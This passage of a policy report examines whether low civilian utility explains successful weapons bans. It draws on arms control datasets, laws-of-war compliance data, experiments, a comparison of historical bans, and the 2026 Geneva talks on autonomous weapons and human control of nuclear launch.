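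Accounts of the request still conflict. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause, partly for fear that China would steal the work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. The companies believed they could plausibly break some encryption with enough computing power, but they had not done so. Two days later the NSA disputed such reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

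Engineers learn which encryption systems to replace by researching their weaknesses, so pausing that research would take something valuable from civilians. Goldwasser (2026) makes this case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Civilians lose much less if a working attack stays secret while they switch to something safer. The companies' public positions fit this distinction, since they are withholding their methods but have not said they will stop the research.

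Secrecy is also more likely to work than the export controls were, because only a few companies have models this capable and none of them has to sell the findings to make money. But it lasts only until someone else finds the same weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

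## Datasets and experiments: what holds across many weapons

The encryption controls collapsed while civilian demand, foreign supply and ease of copying were all growing, so it is hard to tell which caused the collapse. Most of the other cases have a similar problem. Comparing many weapons can help to separate the causes. Researchers have compiled data on arms control agreements, wartime compliance and treaty oversight, and have run experiments with lawyers and the public. None of this work directly measures what civilians stood to lose from a ban, so it is only indirect evidence on whether low civilian utility explains successful bans.

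### Twenty-four technologies and how states limited them

Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used in the modern era as a weapon or weapons platform. They drew candidates from earlier studies, checked them against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, and searched histories of failed talks. This gave them 24 technologies. They split five of these (rockets, spacecraft, drones, firearms and biological weapons) into two periods each because the technologies changed so much over time, for a total of 29 episodes.

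They used case studies to grade each episode as high or low on distinguishability and integration. When the signs of distinguishability conflicted, for example because the military and civilian versions looked different but a factory could quickly switch between them, they judged which sign mattered more. They graded integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy. Chemicals, for example, are graded low for the armed forces and high for the civilian economy. They then recorded whether states had agreed to limit the military uses.

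Vaynman and Volpe left out anything that cannot be a weapon or carry one by itself, including components such as microprocessors, enabling technologies such as propulsion, methods of manufacture, and support functions such as communications and cryptology. They say that most of these technologies would count as highly integrated and hard to distinguish, and that states have never agreed to limit them. Including them would have made their own theory look better, but they thought this would be unfair, because states had little to gain from limiting such things in the first place. The exclusion also removes evidence that might have favoured civilian utility as an explanation, such as encryption, the best single case for that explanation.

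### A recount of the outcomes

Vaynman and Volpe check whether outcomes fit the four zones of their theory, which combine distinguishability and integration. The table below compares civilian integration alone with distinguishability alone by counting the episodes in which states reached at least one agreement. The count is this report's own, based on Vaynman and Volpe's grades.

| Episodes counted | High civilian integration | Low civilian integration | High distinguishability | Low distinguishability |
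|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 10 of 14 (71%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 18 of 18 (100%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Without three deals imposed on defeated powers | 8 of 12 (67%) | 11 of 14 (79%) | 15 of 15 (100%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Without all five episodes that Vaynman and Volpe call neutral | 8 of 12 (67%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 15 of 15 (100%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |

Agreements were slightly rarer for technologies that civilians used widely, and much rarer for technologies whose military form was hard to tell from the civilian one. States failed to agree in seven of the 29 episodes. Four of the failures involved widely used technologies. If the failures had fallen at random, four or more would have been in that group 46 per cent of the time, so that difference could easily be luck. All seven failures were among the 11 hard-to-distinguish episodes, which would happen by chance only about once in 4,700 tries.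 That figure overstates the certainty, because the episodes are not independent and Vaynman and Volpe knew how each one had ended when they graded it.

The three imposed deals covered airships, railcars and torpedoes. Because the victors dictated the terms, these episodes are weak evidence of what states will accept willingly, and excluding them changes the results little. Vaynman and Volpe also treat early firearms and hypersonic vehicles as neutral, because other factors made arms control unattractive. Neither had many civilian uses or produced an agreement. Without those two cases, the civilian gap grows to 25 percentage points, which is still less than half the gap for distinguishability. The estimate for civilian integration therefore depends heavily on two debatable episodes.

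The excluded technologies could matter as much. Suppose the data had included one technology from each of the four excluded kinds, and all four were widely used by civilians, hard to distinguish and without an agreement. The rate for high civilian integration would drop to 10 of 18, or 56 per cent, against 80 per cent for low integration, and the rate for low distinguishability would drop to 4 of 15.

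The full set gives little sign that civilian integration matters among technologies that are equally easy to distinguish. States reached agreements on all eighteen easily distinguished technologies, including the eight that civilians used widely. Of the eleven that were hard to distinguish, states reached agreements on two of the six that civilians used widely and two of the five that they did not.

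Four of the six episodes are failures: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones and recent spacecraft. Armies as well as civilians use all four widely. The other two, chemical and biological technology, are common in the civilian economy but not in the armed forces, and both have treaties. Six episodes are too few to prove much, but wide civilian use did not by itself prevent an agreement in any of them.

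Rockets and biology each come close to a controlled comparison, because only one of their grades changed between the two periods. Rockets' grade for distinguishability rose between the failed talks of the 1960s and the agreements of the 1970s. Vaynman and Volpe raise biology's grade for civilian integration from low to high in 1953. States reached an agreement on biological weapons in both periods, but the later one has no way to check compliance. Growing civilian use may therefore have affected how well states could enforce the ban more than whether they would sign it.

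Some of the grades are open to challenge. Vaynman and Volpe grade lasers as easy to distinguish, but Human Rights Watch conceded that some rangefinders and laser weapons may have nearly the same specifications. Moving lasers to the other group would make the rates 17 of 17 and 5 of 12, so this change alone would not alter the pattern.

### Why an agreement is not a ban that held

These figures measure whether states signed an agreement, and most of the agreements were not bans. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for instance, capped the numbers of tanks, artillery and aircraft. Ships count as a success partly because of the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which collapsed before the Second World War. Biological weapons also count as a success, despite the huge Soviet programme. Technologies with longer episodes also have more chances to produce an agreement, and the episode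 for ships runs from 1869 to 2020.

Integration is also only a proxy for civilian utility, because a widely used technology may have a good substitute. The measure also describes the underlying technology rather than the banned item. Explosives score high because mines and quarries need them, but the landmine treaty did not restrict that use.

The recount is therefore better evidence about how agreements begin than about how they last. It suggests that civilian use makes agreement harder mainly when that use hides military work.

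### Compliance with the laws of war

*Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes a dataset that scores how well each state in a war followed the rules toward each of its enemies on nine subjects, including poison gas and prisoners. Each score combines the severity and frequency of violations. According to *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's later book, the data cover every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991.

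*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) compares eight of the nine subjects, leaving out declarations of war. The table gives the number of warring pairs with usable evidence and the number in which at least one side broke the rules.

| Subject | Warring pairs | Pairs with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 23% |
| Armistices and truces | 34 | 21 | 62% |
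| Bombing from the air | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 | 76% |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 | 93% |
| Wounded soldiers | 59 | 57 | 97% |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 | 97% |
| Civilians | 90 | 88 | 98% |

Violations vary greatly in seriousness, so a rule with a high share of violations may still have had an effect. Across all subjects, Morrow found full compliance in 41 per cent of the cases with evidence, and frequent major violations in only 6 per cent. In his statistical analysis, the subject of a rule affected compliance more than anything else he measured, including the violator's strength and whether it was a democracy.

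None of these rules deprives civilians of anything in peacetime, so differences in civilian utility cannot explain why states broke some of them so much more often than others. Morrow attributes the difference to how easily individual soldiers can break each rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless a commander issues it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. When individual soldiers break a rule, the enemy cannot easily tell whether their government ordered it, and the two sides may start retaliating against each other. This is a form of the detection problem in which observers can see the violation but not who is responsible for it.

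The record for chemical and biological weapons overstates compliance. For other subjects Morrow left out states that could not break the rule, but he assumed that any state could have obtained gas or germs. He also treated a lack of reports as full compliance. Many of the 79 pairs without a violation may therefore consist of states that had no such weapons, and the definition of a ban that held excludes those states. The figure for bombing has a different weakness, because Morrow judged it mainly against a 1938 draft convention that states never signed.

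Retaliation has a clearer effect. In more than 90 per cent of cases, the two sides' records were the same or one step apart on Morrow's four-step scale, which runs from full compliance to none. When one side broke a rule, the other had about a five-in-six chance of breaking it within five days, though Morrow warns that these were not necessarily deliberate reprisals. But the use of gas and germs was mostly one-sided, with both sides using them in only nine of the 23 pairs with a violation. Morrow's examples of states that attacked enemies unable to reply in kind include Japan, which used gas against China from 1937. This supports the simple model's term p·R, the expected value of a rival's restraint, which is close to zero when the rival has no such weapon.

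Chilton notes that civil wars have become more common than wars between states, so Morrow's results may apply less well in future. The data don't cover Syria's chlorine attacks, because they happened after 1991 and in a civil war.

### How much oversight treaties have

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels by how compliance is checked. At the top level, an independent body checks what states do. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third they can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level, with no oversight, contains nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. Seventeen new agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s and none from the 2000s.

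Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust when both sides feel very vulnerable. The timing of verified agreements at least supports the view that politics matters. States signed many in the 1990s and none in the next decade. The civilian value of chemicals, missiles and aircraft did not rise and then collapse around the 1990s, so it cannot explain this change.

Their essay came out of a two-day research event, and they count agreements without scoring whether states kept them. States can also check compliance without formal oversight. Vaynman and Volpe list eight kinds of weapon, including warships, machine guns and lasers, on which states reached agreements that relied entirely on their own intelligence for monitoring. The blinding laser protocol has no inspections and has held. So we can infer little from the 40 per cent figure about how many of these agreements failed.

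### An experiment on lawyers

Canfil's trial, which showed how general wording helps a treaty cover new technology, also tested whether a client's interests sway legal advice. The 450 participants, advanced law students and practising lawyers, competed for about $25,000 in prizes. Canfil asked them to imagine the year 2039, when a treaty limits each country to 1,000 "restricted" satellites. A country has invented a satellite and wants to know whether it counts towards the limit.

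The task had eight versions. The satellite followed either an ordinary repeating path or an unusual one that never exactly repeats, the treaty's terms were either specific or more general, and the client was either a neutral registration office or the government that wanted to launch the satellite.

Participants then wrote a legal opinion and gave a verdict, which Canfil coded on a seven-point scale from confident that the treaty permits the satellite to confident that it restricts it. When the treaty used specific terms, participants readily applied it to the ordinary satellite (estimated effect 1.659) but were very reluctant to apply it to the unusual one (−4.837). Both effects were highly significant. When the terms were general, participants tended to restrict both satellites. Working for the interested government changed the verdict by only −0.272, which was not statistically significant.

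In the version with an interested client, the government said that the satellite would bring "substantial advantages for our country's economic and national security". The wording combines civilian and military benefits, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Since the client made almost no difference, neither benefit seems to have changed how lawyers interpreted the text. But the experiment covers only the legal advice, and the claim is about the government's later decision whether to follow it. The contest also rewarded persuasive writing and had a well-known law professor as a judge, so participants may have been more careful to sound respectable than a government's own lawyers would be.

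Canfil adds two historical cases involving chemical weapons, one of which is the use of tear gas in Vietnam. In 1965 news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces were using a strong tear gas in combat. Other governments argued that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered it, because the text bans "other gases" in general terms. American commanders valued the gas for clearing tunnels, but in 1975 President Ford gave up most battlefield uses so that the United States could join the protocol without appearing to break it. Police forces went on using tear gas, so the restriction took nothing away from civilians. In this case the protocol's general wording and the risk of embarrassment outweighed some military value.

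His other case is less convincing. He argues that states could not find Russia in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention over the 2018 poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, because the convention did not list the nerve agent used, novichok. But the convention's general-purpose criterion also covers unlisted chemicals, so the omission did not make novichok legal.

### Surveys on effectiveness

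Survey experiments test another part of the argument, whether people become less willing to give up a weapon once they learn that it works. The political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published the best-known one on nuclear weapons in 2013. They asked Americans to read about a terrorist laboratory and varied how likely nuclear and conventional strikes were to destroy it. Respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when those weapons had a larger advantage over conventional ones.

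Research on autonomous weapons has similar findings. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed such weapons, and people who were unsure leaned towards caution. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, repeated a version of her question and gave some respondents reasons to want the weapons. Opposition weakened when they learned that other countries were developing the weapons or that the weapons would protect American troops. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an account of a later lecture by Horowitz in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, also reports that protecting troops weakened opposition.

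Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Horowitz defended his approach on the same blog in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, while calling her survey "path-breaking". Their results are compatible, because people may dislike a weapon in the abstract and still accept it once they hear that a rival has it, which is roughly what happened with landmines in Finland and Poland. *Morally Opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020) suggests that opposition to a new technology may come as much from doubts about whether it works as from moral objections.

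These surveys support the military-value explanation, but only to the extent that public opinion affects governments. Most of their questions were about using or developing a weapon, and people might answer differently about a treaty that also binds their rivals.

None of these experiments varied what civilians would lose from a ban. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later survey experiment on autonomous weapons, looked at fears of accidents, doubts about who would be responsible and the indignity of automated killing, which are all objections to the weapon itself. A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could describe a proposed ban to four groups, varying separately whether the army would lose a useful weapon and whether an everyday product would become more expensive, and compare how much each effect reduces support. Officials and legislators would be better subjects than the public,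 because they decide whether a country stays in a treaty.

### The cases side by side

Unlike the datasets, the case histories give some evidence about each banned item and about whether the rule lasted. The next table answers the five questions from the theory section for twelve of these cases. The answers are judgements based on the histories, and they describe the banned item, not the underlying technology.

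| Restriction | Would civilians lose much? | Can words single it out? | Would armies lose much? | Do violations show? | Can outsiders supply it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbows (1139) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Explosive bullets (1868) | No | Yes | Not at first, later yes | Mostly | Partly | Eroded |
| Bombing from the air (1899) | No | Yes | Not at first, later yes | Yes | Yes | Failed |
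| Expanding bullets (1899) | No | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Held |
| Biological weapons (1972) | No | Yes, by purpose | Not if they had nuclear weapons | No | Partly | Held, with one huge breach |
| CFCs (1987) | Yes, until substitutes came | Yes | No | Mostly | Little, because of trade rules | Held |
| Encryption exports (1990s) | Not at first, later yes | Partly | No, the controls helped them | Partly | Yes | Abandoned |
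| Chemical weapons (1993) | No | Yes, by purpose | Little, for most | Mostly | Partly | Held, with breaches |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | No | Yes, by purpose | No | Partly | Partly | Held |
| Nuclear tests (1996) | No longer | Not needed, as it covers all explosions | Less than before | Mostly | Partly | Not in force, but mostly observed |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | No | Yes | Not at first, later yes near Russia | Mostly | Yes | Eroded |
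| Cluster munitions (2008) | No | Yes | Little, for most members | Mostly | Yes | Held so far among members |

Civilians had little to lose in ten of the twelve cases. Five of those ten bans held, one is not in force but states mostly observe it, and four failed or eroded. Low civilian utility is therefore not enough for a ban to succeed. In those last four cases, the armed forces valued the weapon from the start or came to value it. The five bans that held covered weapons that most member states could do without. Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions to cluster munitions, and likewise observe that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective.

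The pattern is partly circular, because an army's behaviour is some of the best evidence of what it values. It is less circular where people judged a weapon's usefulness beforehand. In 1899, delegates at The Hague thought that nobody could aim a bomb from a balloon, and a 1996 study for the ICRC found that mines were of limited use. The bans on both weapons weakened after people stopped finding those assessments persuasive.

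It is much harder to judge whether low civilian utility is necessary, because only two cases in the table, CFCs and encryption, involved things that civilians would badly have missed. The encryption controls did not survive. The CFC ban is still in force, but it counts against the strict version of the claim only if we measure civilian losses before substitutes arrived. The long exemptions for methyl bromide fit a weaker version, in which civilian losses delay a ban or leave gaps in it. The table also lists only adopted bans, so it omits cases in which civilian use prevented one. For example, civil aircraft were one of the obstacles in the failed talks of 1932 to 1934 on abolishing bombers.

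Encryption is the only case in the table where a restriction benefited the armed forces and still collapsed. Military value therefore cannot explain the outcome, though foreign supply might.

Ease of detection explains much less here than in the recount of Vaynman and Volpe's data. The bans on crossbows and bombers failed even though anyone could see those weapons in use, while the ban on biological weapons has mostly held even though violations are very hard to see. A likely reason is that the two sets of evidence concern different stages. States that cannot tell a weapon from its civilian counterpart often fail to reach an agreement, and such failures do not appear among the twelve cases. Once a rule exists, especially one that restricts only use in war, the weapon's military value seems to matter more than ease of detection.

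## Military uses of AI: autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

Civilians do not need autonomous weapons, which choose and attack their own targets, or AI that decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Proposals to ban or restrict the first and to keep people in charge of the second suggest that low civilian utility is not enough to make a ban succeed. After more than ten years of talks, states have no binding rule on autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 a conference in Geneva put the question off until 2028. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep launch decisions with people, after far less negotiation and without a treaty.

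### What a ban on autonomous weapons would take away

Civilians would lose nothing from a ban on autonomous weapons, but they would lose a lot if it also covered the weapons' components and software. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone's computer was a small Chinese unit built around an Nvidia module that companies also use in robots and cameras. Software that can recognise a tank is much like software that counts cattle or finds a lost hiker.

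In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which includes the protocol on blinding lasers, agreed that measures on autonomous weapons should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. This was one of eleven guiding principles they adopted.

A ban on autonomous weapons has been harder to word than the ban on lasers. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, describe two disputes from 2025. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, because they feared that a definition listing fewer functions would include guided missiles. Most other states replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. China, Israel, Russia and the United States also insisted on the word "lethal", while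 most states wanted to drop it so that the rule would also cover weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. Bruun and colleagues think these technical arguments reflect how many weapons each state wants to keep outside a future agreement.

Support has grown for a two-tier rule that would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use in line with the laws of war and limit all others. Armies would give up little under the prohibition, since they cannot lawfully use such weapons anyway, so most of what they would lose militarily would come from the limits.

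Jamming has raised the military value of autonomy. It cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can steer itself over the last stretch to its target no longer needs the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

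Much of that gain would survive a ban. A drone whose pilot picks the target and whose software only follows it is not an autonomous weapon by the definition used here. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam. A force using these substitutes would still lose the ability to hunt for targets beyond the reach of any link and to launch many more drones than it has pilots. This loss probably grows as drones get cheaper.

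The permitted substitute also makes cheating easy. A drone that follows a truck chosen by its pilot can have the same camera, computer and explosive charge as one that chooses the truck itself. Wallach raised this problem about lethal robots. In the simple model, it means that only the expected penalty, S, deters cheating.

Nor could the parties control supply. Dozens of countries make drones, and armed groups assemble them from parts that anyone can order.

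### How armies use autonomous weapons now

Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. Since the 1980s warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Such weapons attack objects, and most proposals would regulate them instead of banning them.

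Evidence of autonomous attacks on people is much weaker. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel called them lethal autonomous weapons but did not establish that the drones had chosen their targets or killed anyone. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out small-scale attacks without a human operator. The account of Russia's V2U drone comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

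More recent evidence does not show a big change. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts but have not been widely deployed. Because these activists want a ban, they have reason to stress the danger, so their statement that deployment is limited is fairly credible. But nobody can be sure, because a strike looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose the target.

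If these weapons are not yet widely used, states still have some chance of a pre-emptive ban, because armies do not yet rely on them. But Lamberth and Scharre note that many militaries see AI as "game-changing", which could make them reluctant to give up uses they have not tried.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2017. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, but the mandate did not specify whether the instrument would be legally binding. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to urge the group to finish this work "with a view to future negotiations". Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus, Burundi and the United States voted against. The United States had supported a similar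 resolution a year earlier, and Bruun and colleagues attribute the change partly to the new administration.

Countries that fear Russia took different positions. Poland, which was already leaving the landmine treaty, abstained in December 2025. Finland was also leaving the treaty, but in September it had joined 41 other states in saying they were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons.

On 22 October 2026, a coalition of 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Italy, asked for 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty at the conference in Geneva. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that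 supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

The convention works by consensus, and Russia held up the agenda on the first day, 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal then changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
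| Thursday evening | The same proposal, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
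| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the final version on 21 November. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the new mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate seems a small advance, because the group must now write an instrument rather than list its elements. But a non-binding text would fulfil the mandate, and Russia or the United States could veto even one of those.

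### The reasons on each side

Most governments at the conference argued that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Many also worry that nobody would be responsible when a machine kills the wrong person. Some supporters stress the need to act quickly. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules by the end of 2026.

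Russia argues that existing law already governs these weapons. At the conference it cited an earlier paper of its own, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Løvold writes that the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The United States prefers voluntary norms, with each government controlling its own weapons under the laws of war. Britain did not join the Irish-led call either.

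Governments and the ICRC disagree about how much human control existing law already requires. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC say the rules on distinguishing soldiers from civilians and avoiding excessive harm implicitly require human control and judgment. The United States says human control and judgment are useful guidance but not a legal requirement. If Austria is right, a treaty would mostly write down a duty that armies already have. If the United States is right, a treaty would take away a freedom, so a government that expects to be good at building autonomous weapons would have more reason to refuse it.

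There is also a humanitarian argument against a ban. Some governments told Guterres in 2025 that military AI could help protect civilians by improving accuracy and making fewer errors than people do. Outsiders cannot test this claim well while armies keep the performance of their weapons secret. Because the argument is about how the weapons work, a two-tier rule could address it by allowing accurate ones.

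None of these objections is about losses to civilian industry. The 2019 principle already included a commitment to protect peaceful uses, which did not bring Russia or the United States any closer to a treaty. The case is good evidence that low civilian utility is not enough even to get a ban adopted. It is weaker evidence on whether civilian utility matters at all, because the talks have not yet reached inspections, which might require access to ordinary drone factories and software.

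### The proposal to leave the consensus forum

Løvold concludes that states serious about rules for AI weapons must now pursue them elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties did.

Bruun and colleagues identify two routes. One is a separate conference outside the UN. The other is the General Assembly, where all UN members take part and can decide by majority vote. Talks there could also cover police use and armed groups, which the CCW discussions mostly leave out. In 2025, most states still thought the CCW was the best forum. The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028.

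A treaty written this way would probably start without Russia and the United States. Supporters can point out that the mine treaty influenced the United States for more than twenty years, although the country never joined. A clear prohibition might also discourage companies and banks from backing such weapons. Lamberth and Scharre give some support to a simple, complete ban, because countries at war have generally complied better with bans that allow no exceptions.

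A treaty outside the CCW could get many members quickly, but the states that most want autonomous weapons would stay out or be the first to leave. The withdrawals from the mine treaty show this risk. A country on Russia's border that gave up autonomous drones would get no Russian restraint in return, and armies that have watched the war in Ukraine are unlikely to think drones are of limited use.

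A narrower treaty that banned only autonomous weapons that target people might do better. The ICRC has proposed banning these weapons since 2021, along with unpredictable autonomous weapons. Armies would give up less military capability under the narrower treaty because they could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, radars and missiles. Compliance would still be hard to verify, since the same drone could attack a truck or the soldier beside it.

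### Keeping nuclear launch decisions with people

Civilians have no use for a machine that can decide to launch nuclear weapons, and most armed forces do not seem to want one either. A government that let a machine make that decision would risk a nuclear war because of a faulty sensor. In September 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused Soviet satellites to report five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false, but a system that launched automatically on such a warning would have started a war.

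Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge:

- In 2022 the United States said in its Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment jointly with it that year.
- In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
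- Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision for its president, though the doctrine does not mention AI.

In June 2025 Guterres urged all states with nuclear weapons to agree that only humans would make nuclear launch decisions. That November the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It called on nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep these systems under human control. The United States and Russia voted against it, although its main demand was close to what the United States had already promised. One likely reason is that the resolution covered warning and communications as well as launch, and nuclear powers dislike outsiders setting rules for any part of their command systems. Such promises are political statements that a new leader could withdraw.

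A few governments have seen some value in automating parts of nuclear launch. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would give a small crew in a bunker the authority to order a launch. According to people who worked on it, even this system left the final step to a human. Under North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces, a strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. This may refer to an automated system or just to a standing order to officers.

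Both governments feared losing their leaders in a first strike, but both could prepare for that without automatic launch. Submarines at sea can survive an attack on the capital, and a leader can authorise officers in advance. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. Automatic launch therefore has little military value for a country with a secure arsenal. It has more value for a country with few missiles and no safe submarines, so North Korea is the most likely exception.

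### Why this looks more like the ban on blinding lasers

Armies have little use for either automatic nuclear launch or blinding lasers, good substitutes exist for both, and the results are horrifying. A ban on automatic launch can also be narrow, forbidding one step in the launch process and leaving the rest alone. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so an agreement would need few members, and no civilian supplier could help an outsider break it.

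In the inequality p·R + S ≥ m + c, civilian utility, c, is zero for both automatic nuclear launch and autonomous drones, but the two differ in military value, m. For a government that thinks automatic launch makes an accidental war more likely, m is negative, because the government is better off without the system even if its rivals build one. It would comply with a ban even if it expected no restraint from rivals and no penalty for cheating, which would make both terms on the left zero. For autonomous drones, m is positive and growing, so a government would comply only if the expected benefit of rivals' restraint plus the penalty for cheating were at least as large as m.

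The comparison with lasers is also imperfect because there was some demand for blinding lasers when states banned them, whereas no government is known to be planning to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. If none ever does, that will be weak evidence that the promises restrained anyone.

The narrow rule that humans must make the launch decision also leaves the more attractive uses of AI untouched. A computer may still analyse satellite data, judge whether an attack is under way and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might simply accept its advice. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decision. The American promise of 2022 addresses AI's influence on the president by including the actions that inform a decision, while the Lima statement mentions only the decision.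 Armed forces would give up more under a rule on warning systems, because faster analysis gives leaders more time.

### How anyone could check

Lamberth and Scharre use nuclear command as their example of an AI use that a rival probably could not observe. A missile launched by a program looks the same as one launched by a crew, and by then it is too late for verification to help. Inspections would be very dangerous for the host, because an inspector who learned how launch orders travel would also learn how to block them. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between verification and security.

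The United States and Russia have already made a nuclear promise that neither could verify. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed, as a gesture of good will, to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries, though crews could restore the old targets within minutes. A promise to keep nuclear launch under human control would be stronger because each side has its own reason to keep it.

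Governments could still make cheating a little harder to hide. They could describe in general terms which steps need a person, or explain their procedures to one another in private talks. They could also agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, which rivals could see more easily than software. Such an agreement would require Russia to give up Poseidon, its long-range nuclear torpedo, which would be a real military loss.

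For autonomous drones, Lamberth and Scharre suggest several checks, each with a serious drawback. Inspectors could examine a weapon's software, but its owner could update it after they left. Devices that report every change would solve that problem, but an innocent update on the eve of a conflict might look like a breach. Manufacturers could fix the permitted program in hardware that nobody can rewrite. States could instead ban all armed small drones, autonomous or not, because inspectors can see a warhead but not an algorithm. Neither Russia nor Ukraine would consider that while such drones cause much of the battlefield damage. Rules about visible behaviour might work better at sea, where uncrewed ships could, for example, be required to keep a certain distance from other vessels and signal before using force.

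### Two forecasts for controls on military AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail, because AI falls in the dead zone of their theory. Lamberth and Scharre think states can still limit particular applications, as they limited exploding bullets without banning explosives. They disagree partly because Vaynman and Volpe are forecasting for the whole technology, while Lamberth and Scharre are forecasting for single uses of it.

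The record so far on autonomous weapons favours Vaynman and Volpe. The talks have produced no limits, and separating the use from the technology has not helped much, because a banned drone and a permitted one may differ only in software. But this failure supports their prediction more than their explanation. They expect states to fail because the inspections needed to catch cheating would expose too much. Russia and the United States objected at a much earlier stage, to having any binding rules, and Watts's rule that states resist limits on effective weapons would explain that just as well.

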